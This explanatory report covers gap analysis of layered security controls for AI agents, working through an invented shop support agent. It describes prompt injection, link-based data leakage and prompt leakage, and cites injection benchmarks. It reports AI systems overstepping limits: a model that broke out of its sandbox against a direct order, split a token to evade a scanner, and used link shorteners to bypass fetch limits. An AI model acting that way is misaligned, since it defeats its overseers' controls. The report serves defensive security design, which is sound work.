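# Gap analysis of layered security controls for AI systems

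## Controls, layers and gaps

Gap analysis of layered security controls is a method for finding the risks that the protections around an AI system leave open. Organisations rarely rely on a single protection. They write rules for the model, scan inputs, restrict what the software can access, cap what it can spend and log what happened. Each of these is a *control*, a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits a harmful event. For each risk on a list, the analyst checks which controls address it and how well. A *gap* is a risk that no control addresses, or that only weak or barely tested controls address.

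The method comes from ordinary information security. It is harder to apply to AI systems because they contain a language model, which receives both instructions and data as text and may respond differently to the same input.

### The parts of an AI application

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, states in its *AI Security Overview*, "The model is not the system." A test result for the model alone may not hold for the product that a company builds around it.

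The model is a program that receives text and produces text. The developer places a *system prompt* before the user's words, with standing instructions that describe the job and its limits. The surrounding software then adds whatever else the task needs, such as company documents, notes from earlier sessions or results from other programs. The model receives all of this as one long input. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) point out in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* that current language models do not rigorously separate the developer's and user's instructions from untrusted material in that input.

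*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. Sometimes the attacker is the user. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the application will read for another person, such as an email or a web page. The attacker can hide the text from human readers by using white letters on a white background (Microsoft, 2025), but a plain text file also works.

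Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which grounds the model's answers in fetched documents. The software splits source documents into pieces, indexes them for search, and inserts the pieces that best match a query into the prompt. OWASP identifies two weak points. First, the index rarely enforces the access permissions of the system the documents came from, so the model may receive passages that the user has no right to see. Second, anyone who can write to a source, such as a shared drive or a ticketing system, can get text into the model's prompt without using the application.

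A *tool* is a function in ordinary software that the model can call, for instance to query a database, send a message or make a payment. The model outputs a request, and the surrounding software executes it using *credentials*, the keys or tokens that identify a caller to a database or payment service. An application whose model plans steps and calls tools is an *agent*. An agent's credentials set the outer limit on what a misled model can bring about.

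Just displaying a model's answer can leak private data. If the answer contains an image link, the user's browser fetches the image automatically. An attacker who gets the model to put private data in the link's address therefore receives that data without anyone clicking.

A control can sit at any point along this path. A company can restrict who may add documents to the index, scan text before the model reads it, put rules in the system prompt, or train the model to ignore planted instructions. After the model produces its output, software can inspect the text, check a tool request before executing it, strip unsafe links from the display, and log the whole sequence. The database or payment service can also refuse a tool request. The company that deploys the application controls most of these points, even when a supplier runs the model. OWASP leaves that company, as the customer, responsible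 for prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring.

### What a control does, and how it acts

Security practitioners commonly sort controls by their purpose. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, uses six functions in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework. Govern covers strategy, and Identify covers understanding an organisation's own risks. Protect covers safeguards that make an event less likely or less harmful, Detect covers finding attacks, Respond covers containing an incident, and Recover covers restoring what it damaged. For a single AI application, it is convenient to group controls by whether they prevent attacks, detect them, limit their damage or help the organisation recover. This grouping keeps NIST's sequence but adds a separate category for limits set in advance to keep the damage from a successful attack small.

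Detection needs particular care in such a list because a detector doesn't block attacks itself. Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier, for example, looks for injected instructions, but when it flags a prompt, the application must still block the prompt or take some other defensive action. If the application only logs the flag, it records the harm without preventing it.

Controls also differ in how they act, and three kinds matter here. The first is an instruction to the model, such as a sentence in the system prompt. It can change what the model tends to do but does not enforce anything.

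Probabilistic detection estimates whether a piece of text or an action is harmful. The estimate often comes from a *guard model*, a separate model that classifies inputs, outputs or proposed actions as allowed or not. A general chat model used in this role is called an *LLM judge*. A detector's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and a *false refusal* is a harmless request it blocks. Making the detector stricter usually lowers the miss rate but causes more false refusals, so the miss rate alone is little help in judging whether a company could use the detector in practice.

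*Enforcement outside the model* is a limit that ordinary software applies regardless of what the model outputs. Díaz and colleagues describe a policy engine, a program that intercepts each tool request and checks it against fixed rules before the request is carried out. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Persuasive text cannot change how the engine applies these rules, because it checks only the amount.

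Microsoft makes much the same distinction, between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails. It classes system prompts as probabilistic. A deterministic guarantee covers only particular attacks, so a spending limit doesn't restrict what the agent writes in an email. Fixed rules also handle context poorly. Reading a document and then sending an email is routine when the user wants a summary sent to a colleague, but it is data theft when a planted instruction caused it. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell these cases apart with a simple static rule, so they add guard models and adversarial training (showing the model many attacks during development, with the safe response to each). Microsoft considers reliable deterministic detection of prompt injection an open research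 problem.

Human approval falls between these categories. Copilot can draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. The software enforces this step, but whether it helps depends on how carefully the user reads the draft, and someone who has already reviewed dozens that day may miss problems.

### Defence in depth

Organisations combine different kinds of control because each kind fails in its own way. *Layered controls*, or *defence in depth*, are several controls arranged so that a failure of one need not lead to harm. The usual picture of this comes from accident research, where *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares the defences of hospitals and power stations to slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others consist of people or procedures. Every slice has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one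 slice normally does no damage, because the next slice stops the hazard. Harm follows when the holes in many slices line up at the same moment and let the hazard through.

Reason traced the holes to two sources. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that result from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and they may lie dormant for years. He thought the specific forms of active failures were hard to foresee, whereas an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong. Gap analysis is largely a search for latent conditions, such as a payment credential with far wider powers than the agent needs.

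Holes in different layers are independent less often than the picture suggests. According to *Swiss cheese model*, an entry from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, several protections in a hospital may share a failure mode, so their holes line up more often than chance would predict. For example, one rushed shift can cause errors in both the labelling of an X-ray and the surgeon's check of it. Similarly, two AI classifiers trained on the same collection of known attacks will tend to miss the same new one.

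The metaphor fits deliberate attacks even less well. Perneger (2005) observed in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That focus suits accidents such as mislabelled X-rays, but an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, looks for an input that passes every layer. The relevant measure is then the *joint miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates gives this figure only if the layers fail independently.

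Perneger also surveyed 85 people, mostly from healthcare policy and quality management, who said that they knew Reason's model well. Only 14 of them recognised that a procedure which softens the consequences of an error also counts as a slice. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact share means little, but a list of an AI system's controls should include procedures of this kind. For example, a refund cap doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the money lost when an injection succeeds and may be the most important layer.

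### Comparing the protection in place with the protection needed

In NIST's framework, gap analysis compares a Current Profile, which records the security outcomes an organisation achieves now and to what extent, with a Target Profile, which records the outcomes it has chosen to aim for. The organisation first sets the scope, which can be as narrow as one system or one kind of threat, and gathers its policies, requirements and existing practices. It then writes the profiles, analyses the differences and draws up a prioritised plan of action. After carrying out the plan, it updates the profiles, and it can repeat the cycle as often as needed.

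The Current Profile covers outcomes that an organisation is achieving "(or attempting to achieve)". It can therefore list attempts alongside achievements, and readers can't tell them apart unless it also records the extent to which each outcome is achieved. A NIST quick-start guide is stricter and refers to an assessed Current Profile. The distinction matters a great deal for AI systems because so many of their controls are attempts. For example, a sentence in a system prompt is evidence of what the developer wanted, but it doesn't show whether the system does it.

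How much protection an application needs depends on what it can read and do. A chatbot that answers questions from public web pages needs no spending limit. If it gains a payment tool, the missing limit becomes a gap, even though no control was removed. Analysts usually record gaps and coverage in a *control matrix*, a table with risks or assets on one axis and controls or security functions on the other. Some risk, called *residual risk*, always remains after controls are applied, and an organisation has to decide whether it can accept it.

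### An invented example: the support agent

The rest of this report uses a single example to illustrate the method. The shop, its agent and all figures about them are invented, but the design is ordinary. For instance, *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) discusses the security of agents that can issue refunds and modify databases.

The shop sells household goods online, and its agent answers customers' emails. Suppose a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The surrounding software identifies the customer's account without input from the model. The model reads the email together with its system prompt, searches a knowledge base for the returns policy and requests the customer's order from the database. It then requests a $60 refund from the payment service and writes a reply, which the software sends. No employee approves any of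 these steps.

The shop has six controls:

| Control | Where it sits | What it does | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt that forbids refunds above $100 and disclosure of other customers' data | In the text that the model reads | Prevents | Instruction to the model |
| Classifier that scans incoming emails for injected instructions | Before the model | Detects, and prevents when the software holds back a flagged email | Probabilistic detection |
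| Output filter for personal data | Between the model and the outgoing email | Detects, and prevents when the software holds back a flagged reply | Probabilistic detection |
| Order database that releases only the authenticated customer's records | In the database | Prevents | Enforcement outside the model |
| Cap of $100 per refund | In the payment service | Limits damage | Enforcement outside the model |
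| Logs that an employee reviews weekly | After the event | Detects, and helps with recovery | Human review |

The shop implements two of its rules both in the system prompt and in other software. The prompt states the $100 refund limit, and the payment service checks it. The prompt also forbids showing one customer another's orders, and a database restriction enforces this. If an email leads the model to request a $400 refund, the prompt instruction has failed, but the payment service still rejects the request.

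A control's scope matters as much as its type. The classifier reads only incoming emails. The cap applies to each refund separately, and the database restriction covers order records but not the knowledge base. Up to a week can pass before an employee sees an event in the logs.

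## Why one control or a system prompt is not enough

The support agent's $100 refund limit exists in two places, as a sentence in the system prompt and as a check in the payment service. A developer may be tempted to write only the sentence, because it takes a minute and the check seems unnecessary if the agent correctly refuses a dozen test emails.

### How a rule in the prompt reaches the model

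A language model works on *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It receives all its input, from the system prompt to the customer's email, as one long sequence of tokens. Special markers in the sequence show where the developer's text ends and the customer's begins. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the reply or tool request is complete.

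The sentence "never refund more than $100" makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, as does every sentence in the customer's email. The model does not execute it as a rule. The markers that separate the system prompt from the email are also tokens, and they affect the output only because developers trained the model on examples in which text after one marker took precedence over text after another. Following the system prompt is therefore a learned tendency. It is usually strong when the input resembles the training examples, but nothing guarantees it when the input doesn't.

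Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model follows a planted request. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) asked a small model to summarise a document that contained a planted request for a tool call. The model made the call in 50% of samples when the request was worded as a requirement from the document's owner, and in 4% when it was worded as an urgent system notice. Each figure is based on only 24 samples, but the gap is too wide to be chance. A database permission would have applied the same rule to both requests.

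### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

An older security problem, *SQL injection*, looks similar. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up an order by pasting whatever the visitor types into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of an order number can change the query, and the database may return every customer's orders. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the value to fill it. The database treats that text as a value even if it contains SQL, so it looks for an order with that strange number and finds none.

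In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against applying this comparison to language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, argues that a model has no equivalent of the gap. A developer can label the customer's email as data, but the model processes both the label and the email as tokens from which to predict the next one. David C regards detection, special training and the marking of untrusted text as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He judges, without claiming proof, that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the parameterised query.

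David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The support agent's credential can issue refunds and a customer's can't, but a customer can send an email that misleads the model into issuing one. Programmers can fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C sees no such fix for a language model, so he calls it "inherently confusable".

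A designer should therefore assume that an attacker may gain full use of the model's tools. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The shop's order database satisfies this rule, because a customer who hijacks the agent obtains only their own orders. The refund tool violates it, because the agent issues refunds based on customers' emails even though no customer has the right to approve their own refund. The $100 cap limits the losses from this mismatch but does not remove it. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology.

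*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that it runs, and enforcing security rules in the system around it. The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always find a way past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Developers' recent results, discussed below, cast some doubt on whether attackers will always succeed.

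### A leaked prompt and a disobeyed prompt

Someone outside the company may learn a system prompt's text, or the model may act against the prompt's instructions. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, addresses both problems by advising developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control.

The harm from a leak depends on what the prompt contains. If the shop had put its payment credential there, an attacker who extracted it could call the payment service directly, without going through the agent, and the email classifier and output filter would have nothing to inspect. Keeping credentials out of the prompt prevents this. If the prompt contains only the refund limit, a leak does the shop very little harm. OWASP points out that attackers can work out most such rules anyway by sending requests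 and watching how the application responds.

An attacker can get a model to disobey its system prompt without ever seeing the prompt. Anyone can guess that a shop limits refunds and write an email designed to get around the limit, and hiding the prompt better does nothing to prevent this. A leak can still help the attacker tailor an attack to the exact wording of a rule. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids external links and code execution, then uses prompt injection to override those rules and run code remotely.

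OWASP also describes a banking chatbot whose prompt states a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and warns that disclosing the limit would help attackers exceed it. Disclosure would help only if the prompt alone enforces the limit, because a customer gains nothing from knowing the figure when the bank's transaction system checks the amount. Without such a check, a customer who has never read the prompt may exceed the limit too. OWASP likewise identifies the underlying fault as delegating authorisation checks to the model, and recommends running them outside the model in a deterministic, auditable form.

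### How often models follow injected instructions

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how well a protective instruction in the prompt works. They built agents for 13 tasks, with 12 tools that could read emails and files, send messages and change the settings of industrial equipment. The agents ran on two openly available Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, both small by current standards. In each attack episode, the model read a tool result that contained a planted instruction and then proposed its next tool call. They tested every defence on each model in 156 attack episodes and 78 episodes without an attack.

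The table gives results for five of the nine setups. Each cell lists the 1.5-billion model's figure first, then the 7-billion model's.

| Defence | Model proposes the attacker's call | Attacker's goal carried out | Harmless task completed | Unauthorised action without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 86% | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% | 40% / 0% |
| Protective instruction in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% | 35% / 0% |
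| Marking of untrusted text, plus a detector | 12% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% | 31% / 0% |
| Monitor outside the model | 64% / 84% | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Monitor, marking and detector together | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The column for proposed calls measures the model's output, whether or not the defence then blocks the call, while the column for the attacker's goal measures the whole system after the defence has acted. The remaining columns come from the episodes without an attack. Task completion shows how much a defence reduces the system's usefulness, and the last column shows how often an unauthorised action went through because of the model's own mistake.

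The protective instruction made no detectable difference to the smaller model. It cut how often the larger model followed the attacker's instructions from 86% to 55%, but the attacker still succeeded more often than not. With this defence, the columns for proposed calls and for the attacker's goal show the same figures because the software runs the model's proposed calls without checking them.

The monitor is ordinary software that permits only the tool calls the user's task requires and stops confidential data from leaving. With the monitor in place, the larger model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of episodes, but the attacker succeeded in only 8%. All of those successes came from one task, in which the planted instruction led the agent to put false information into a report it was allowed to write. The monitor could check that the agent was writing to the right file, but not that the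 contents were true.

With the detector, no attack on the larger model succeeded in 156 episodes, a better score than the monitor's. That result deserves some weight, and it contradicted the researchers' own simulation, which assumed that a persistent attacker would wear down every defence of this kind. But the researchers fixed the attack texts in advance and did not adapt them to the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others, who broke 12 recent defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The detector may also do worse against an attacker who adapts.

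Current commercial models resist injection far better than these small ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its report of the model's test results, includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the main comparisons. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5%, and against the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic has an interest in how it compares with its competitors, but the spread between models is large.

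The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results on every injection test. It also reported that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without Anthropic's additional safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, so better resistance to planted instructions does not imply better resistance to a malicious user.

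A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent built on the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. A company that builds its own agent on such a model needs to know which figure applies to it. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure had risen to 78.6%. Both models are now out of date, but a buyer who had read only the coding result would have greatly underestimated the risk in a graphical interface.

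The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time in a single attempt. The formula would then predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The formula overstates the danger, presumably because some scenarios resist every attempt, but the single-attempt rate understates it far more. Schneier on Security reasonably concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

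### Rules broken without an attacker

Models also break written rules when nobody is trying to mislead them. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses et al., 2026) tested this using 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security operations centre, where staff respond to malware and break-ins. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, drafted two response plans for each incident, one with the rules written out in the prompt and one without. A plan could contain any of five actions, such as collecting forensic evidence or restoring a computer to service. Restoring a computer and isolating one from the network both required approval. In both versions of the prompt, the list of actions marked which ones required approval.

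Writing out the rules in the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's share of plans with a violation from 54% to 47% but raised Claude's from 36% to 87%. Three repetitions gave almost the same rate for Claude, but Barbieri and colleagues did not test any explanation for the rise. A developer who had tested the prompt on GPT-5.2 and then switched to Claude could have made compliance worse with text intended to improve it.

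An ordinary program then deleted every action in the plans that required approval and had none. It removed 466 actions, and the violation rate dropped to almost zero. That drop was largely guaranteed, because the program applied the same rules that defined a violation. A more informative result is that the plans kept every step they had shared with the human analysts' own responses, so by that measure the deletions removed no useful work. The violations were also fairly mild, because an analyst was going to review each plan and the models returned only a list of actions, with no place to note that an action was awaiting approval.

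OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more consequential case, involving an internal model designed to work for long periods without supervision. Staff gave it a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions ask participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, was supposed to block outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in it and then published the result.

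The benchmark's instructions were ordinary text about how to take part, with nothing malicious planted in them, yet the model followed them over a direct order. Earlier, less persistent models had given up on the submission when the sandbox blocked them, so the same order had appeared to work. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries.

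Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports comparable cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The company found minimal real-world impact. Its newer models cross such boundaries less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 test scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. Most of those scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday work, but they show that the tendency can change a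 great deal from one model to the next.

### Other single controls

The OpenAI sandbox was a control outside the model, and it also failed. A single control outside the prompt is still not enough, partly because most controls address only a few kinds of attack.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) tries to measure how many attacks a single defence can cover. It focuses on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call tools on outside servers. The paper sorts 23 attacks on these agents into seven categories, including malicious instructions in a tool's description, tools that change after the user has approved them, and data that passes from one server to another without permission. It then records which categories each of 12 existing defences addresses. No single defence covered more than 34%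 of the attacks.

A defence may do its own job well and still score low because it leaves other threats uncovered. MCP-Guard, which scans for malicious instructions, scores 30% and offers little protection against a tool that changes after approval. ETDI deals with changed tools by fixing each one to a signed version, but it does nothing about data leaking between servers.

The count is rough. Acharya and Gupta compared descriptions of the defences with their list of attacks and did not run any attacks, so "covered" means that a defence addresses an attack, not that it stops it. All 23 attacks count equally, however likely or harmful they are. The entry with 34% is MCPSecBench, a benchmark for testing agents, which blocks nothing by itself. Elsewhere in the paper, it is listed as covering five attacks fully and four partly, so its score depends on how much a partial match counts. Two of the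 entries at 30% are general guidance that a company would still have to put into practice. Acharya and Gupta's proposed combination of four layers reaches 91%, but they describe that figure as theoretical, and nobody has built the system. The table supports the modest conclusion that existing defences specialise, but it doesn't measure how much risk remains after a company installs one.

A control can have small gaps even within the area it covers. An OpenAI scanner blocked commands containing an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access. OpenAI's long-running model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them when the command ran, so the scanner never received the complete string. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar gap in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It asked developers to approve many commands that could send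 data to unknown addresses, but allowed the network command "ping" without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them inside the address that "ping" looked up.

A second control could have caught either case, provided it did not have the same blind spot.

### What prompts and training can do

System prompts are still useful, and developers have found ways to make models follow them more reliably. In *instruction-priority training*, they give the model examples in which instructions from different sources conflict and reward it for following the source with higher authority. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains the sentence "forward this conversation to the following address", they reward the model for summarising the page without forwarding anything. OpenAI calls its ranking a "chain of command", in which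 the company's own rules come first, then the application developer's rules, then the user's requests. This training is one plausible reason recent models have low injection rates, although the published rates do not isolate its effect.

Training can also help when a model loses track of rules. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them following those instructions for longer. The company combined this training with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session.

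Prompts work well for controlling ordinary behaviour. A shop can change its agent's tone, add a seasonal returns policy or limit the agent to household goods by editing a few sentences, without retraining the model. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions. Many report benefits, including fewer unsafe outputs and better adherence to company policy. Others report that models remain unsafe despite explicit safety instructions, or follow values built in by training more reliably than values a user specifies. Neumann and colleagues are mainly concerned that regulators might treat the text of a prompt as evidence of how a system behaves, which they warn can give a "false sense of control". A company that reviews its own prompts can make the same mistake.

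Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in an evaluation called Siren and left useful resources just outside the permitted area. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that the models tried to cross the boundary less often when the instructions stated the rules explicitly. It also reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for managed agents, tells customers not to treat the model's behaviour as a security control and to restrict the network addresses an agent can reach.

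### Why a lower rate is still not a limit

Suppose the invented shop had no check in its payment service and relied on the sentence in the prompt. An attacker writes an email claiming that the shop has raised its refund limit for faulty appliances, and asks for $2,000. If 2% of such emails succeed and the attacker sends 1,000, the shop can expect to pay about 20 refunds, or $40,000. Better training might halve the success rate, but the attacker can then send twice as many emails or ask for twice as much. The sentence in the prompt does not limit the size or number of refunds the shop could pay.

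The check in the payment service only compares the requested amount with $100, so the wording of the email has no effect on it. If the check works as intended, which the shop has to test, no refund above $100 will go through. The attacker can still ask for refunds of $100 or less, and the check will let them through. Restricting those requires another rule, such as a limit per customer or per day.

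The shop can also verify the check more thoroughly than the sentence in the prompt. A programmer can read the check's few lines of code and establish what they do for every possible amount. The shop can test the prompt only by trying emails and counting failures, and finding none doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. The detector that let no attack through in 156 episodes could, on the usual statistical estimate, still have a true failure rate of about 2%, even against the same kinds of attack. If the supplier replaces the model, the shop has to test the prompt again, but the check still compares the amount with 100 in the same way.

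The sentence is still worth keeping. Without it, the model might offer a customer $400 and then, when the payment service rejects the request, send an apology or a false confirmation. Some rules exist only in the prompt because they involve no number or permission that software could check. For example, the shop may want its agent never to promise a delivery date, but an email can word that promise in countless ways. To enforce that rule, the shop depends on the model's tendency to follow the prompt and on any detector the shop adds, and it should plan for some promises to get through.

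## Choosing a threat list and a control matrix

Gap analysis compares a list of things that could go wrong with a list of protections. An analyst who wrote both from memory would rely heavily on what the organisation already does. Someone who starts from the support agent's six controls will think of oversized refunds and leaked orders, because the shop built the controls with those in mind, but may never consider an attacker who sends thousands of long emails to run up the shop's bill for the model. Published threat lists help an analyst notice missing threats, and published control catalogues help with missing protections. A control matrix then shows which protections address which threats.

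### Threat lists

A common starting point is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order, shown below with each risk's place in the 2025 edition. The examples apply the categories to the invented shop.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example at the shop |
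|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A planted instruction in an email changes what the agent does |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The agent's credential allows more than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A software library the agent depends on contains malicious code |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data from which the model learns |
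| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | An attacker triggers expensive computation at the shop's cost |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The agent invents a returns policy |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the system prompt or the tool descriptions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index returns a passage that the customer has no right to see |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The software displays an unsafe link from the model's reply |

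Hidden context exposure broadens the 2025 entry on system prompt leakage to cover anything in the model's input that users are not supposed to see.

For this edition, OWASP combined a vote by practitioners with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. The vote made up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter, according to the security vendor Invicti in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims seldom reported injection to vulnerability databases, and we can't tell from the incident numbers which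 explanation is right. Misinformation, which had few votes but many incidents, ended up seventh.

The ranking is therefore a weighted opinion about the whole industry, and the shop should not use it to rank its own risks. An agent that misquotes the returns policy every day may cost the shop more than injection does.

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated December 2025. The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as something that acts, with tools and with memory that lasts between sessions. The agentic list's entries include hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. The shop needs both lists because its support agent issues refunds without an employee's approval.

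The OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats by whether they arise during development, through the model's input, or while the system runs. This helps divide the work. The shop does not train its model, so it has to ask its supplier about most development-time threats, but it can deal with many input threats itself. Sorting by phase does not rank the threats by importance, though.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Like MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue, ATLAS arranges attacks by *tactic* (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and *technique* (how they do it). ATLAS is more useful for planning an attack test than a list of ten broad categories.

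The most detailed criticism of ATLAS among recent frameworks comes from a competitor, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). In it, Chang, Saade and colleagues call ATLAS one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind but find gaps in its treatment of harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and systems in which several agents work together. They also object that it relies on documented attacks rather than anticipating new ones, and that it does not prescribe controls. They find OWASP's lists too short by design, lacking detail on how attacks unfold, and hard to turn into controls.

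Cisco sells security products, and the report promotes Cisco's own framework. In its comparison table, that framework gets a "Yes" on all seven dimensions, and none of the others gets more than one. Some of the ratings are also out of date. The table rates OWASP "No" on attacks through several media, but the 2026 edition extends prompt injection to instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as Invicti reports. The ATLAS ratings also date from December 2025, so an analyst should check them against the current version of ATLAS.

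The point about documented attacks is harder to dismiss, because it follows from how MITRE builds the catalogue. A technique that somebody has already used deserves attention, but an attack's absence from ATLAS is weak evidence that it is unlikely. Cisco's alternative divides 19 attacker objectives into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, 25 of which are categories of harmful content. It includes specific attacks that a broad category can hide, such as replacing a tool after the user has approved it. A small organization would struggle to maintain a matrix with 112 rows, but it could read the subtechniques once to look for anything missing from its shorter list.

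NIST also has a taxonomy, AI 100-2, which covers attacks on machine-learning systems, such as poisoning training data or stealing a model. NIST states that the taxonomy's terms are not meant to be exhaustive.

The analyst has to translate each relevant category in a published list into events specific enough to compare with particular controls. "Excessive agency" is too broad to be a useful row in a matrix, because the shop could not say whether it has dealt with it, so the analyst could replace it with events such as "a customer obtains refunds for goods that arrived intact." The analyst also has to add problems that come from the business itself, such as a promised delivery date that the shop cannot meet, because no published list will contain them.

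### Three forms of control matrix

The gaps an analyst can find with a matrix depend on what its rows and columns represent. In *The AI Defense Matrix*, Zeltser and Yu put assets in the rows and the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in the columns. For each of the 48 cells, the analyst checks whether the organisation has a process or technology that performs that function for that asset, then marks the cell covered, partial or absent.

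The eight kinds of asset are the platforms that run models, the tools that coordinate agents, AI-generated code, the gateways that carry traffic to AI services, the model, its training data, the data it handles at runtime, and the identities and credentials of agents. The runtime row includes prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory. Zeltser and Yu suggest defences against prompt injection under Protect, and ending a session or isolating a document source under Respond. The shop scans emails for injected instructions, which it can enter under Protect. It has no procedure for isolating a poisoned document in its knowledge base, a gap that a team focused mainly on prevention could easily overlook.

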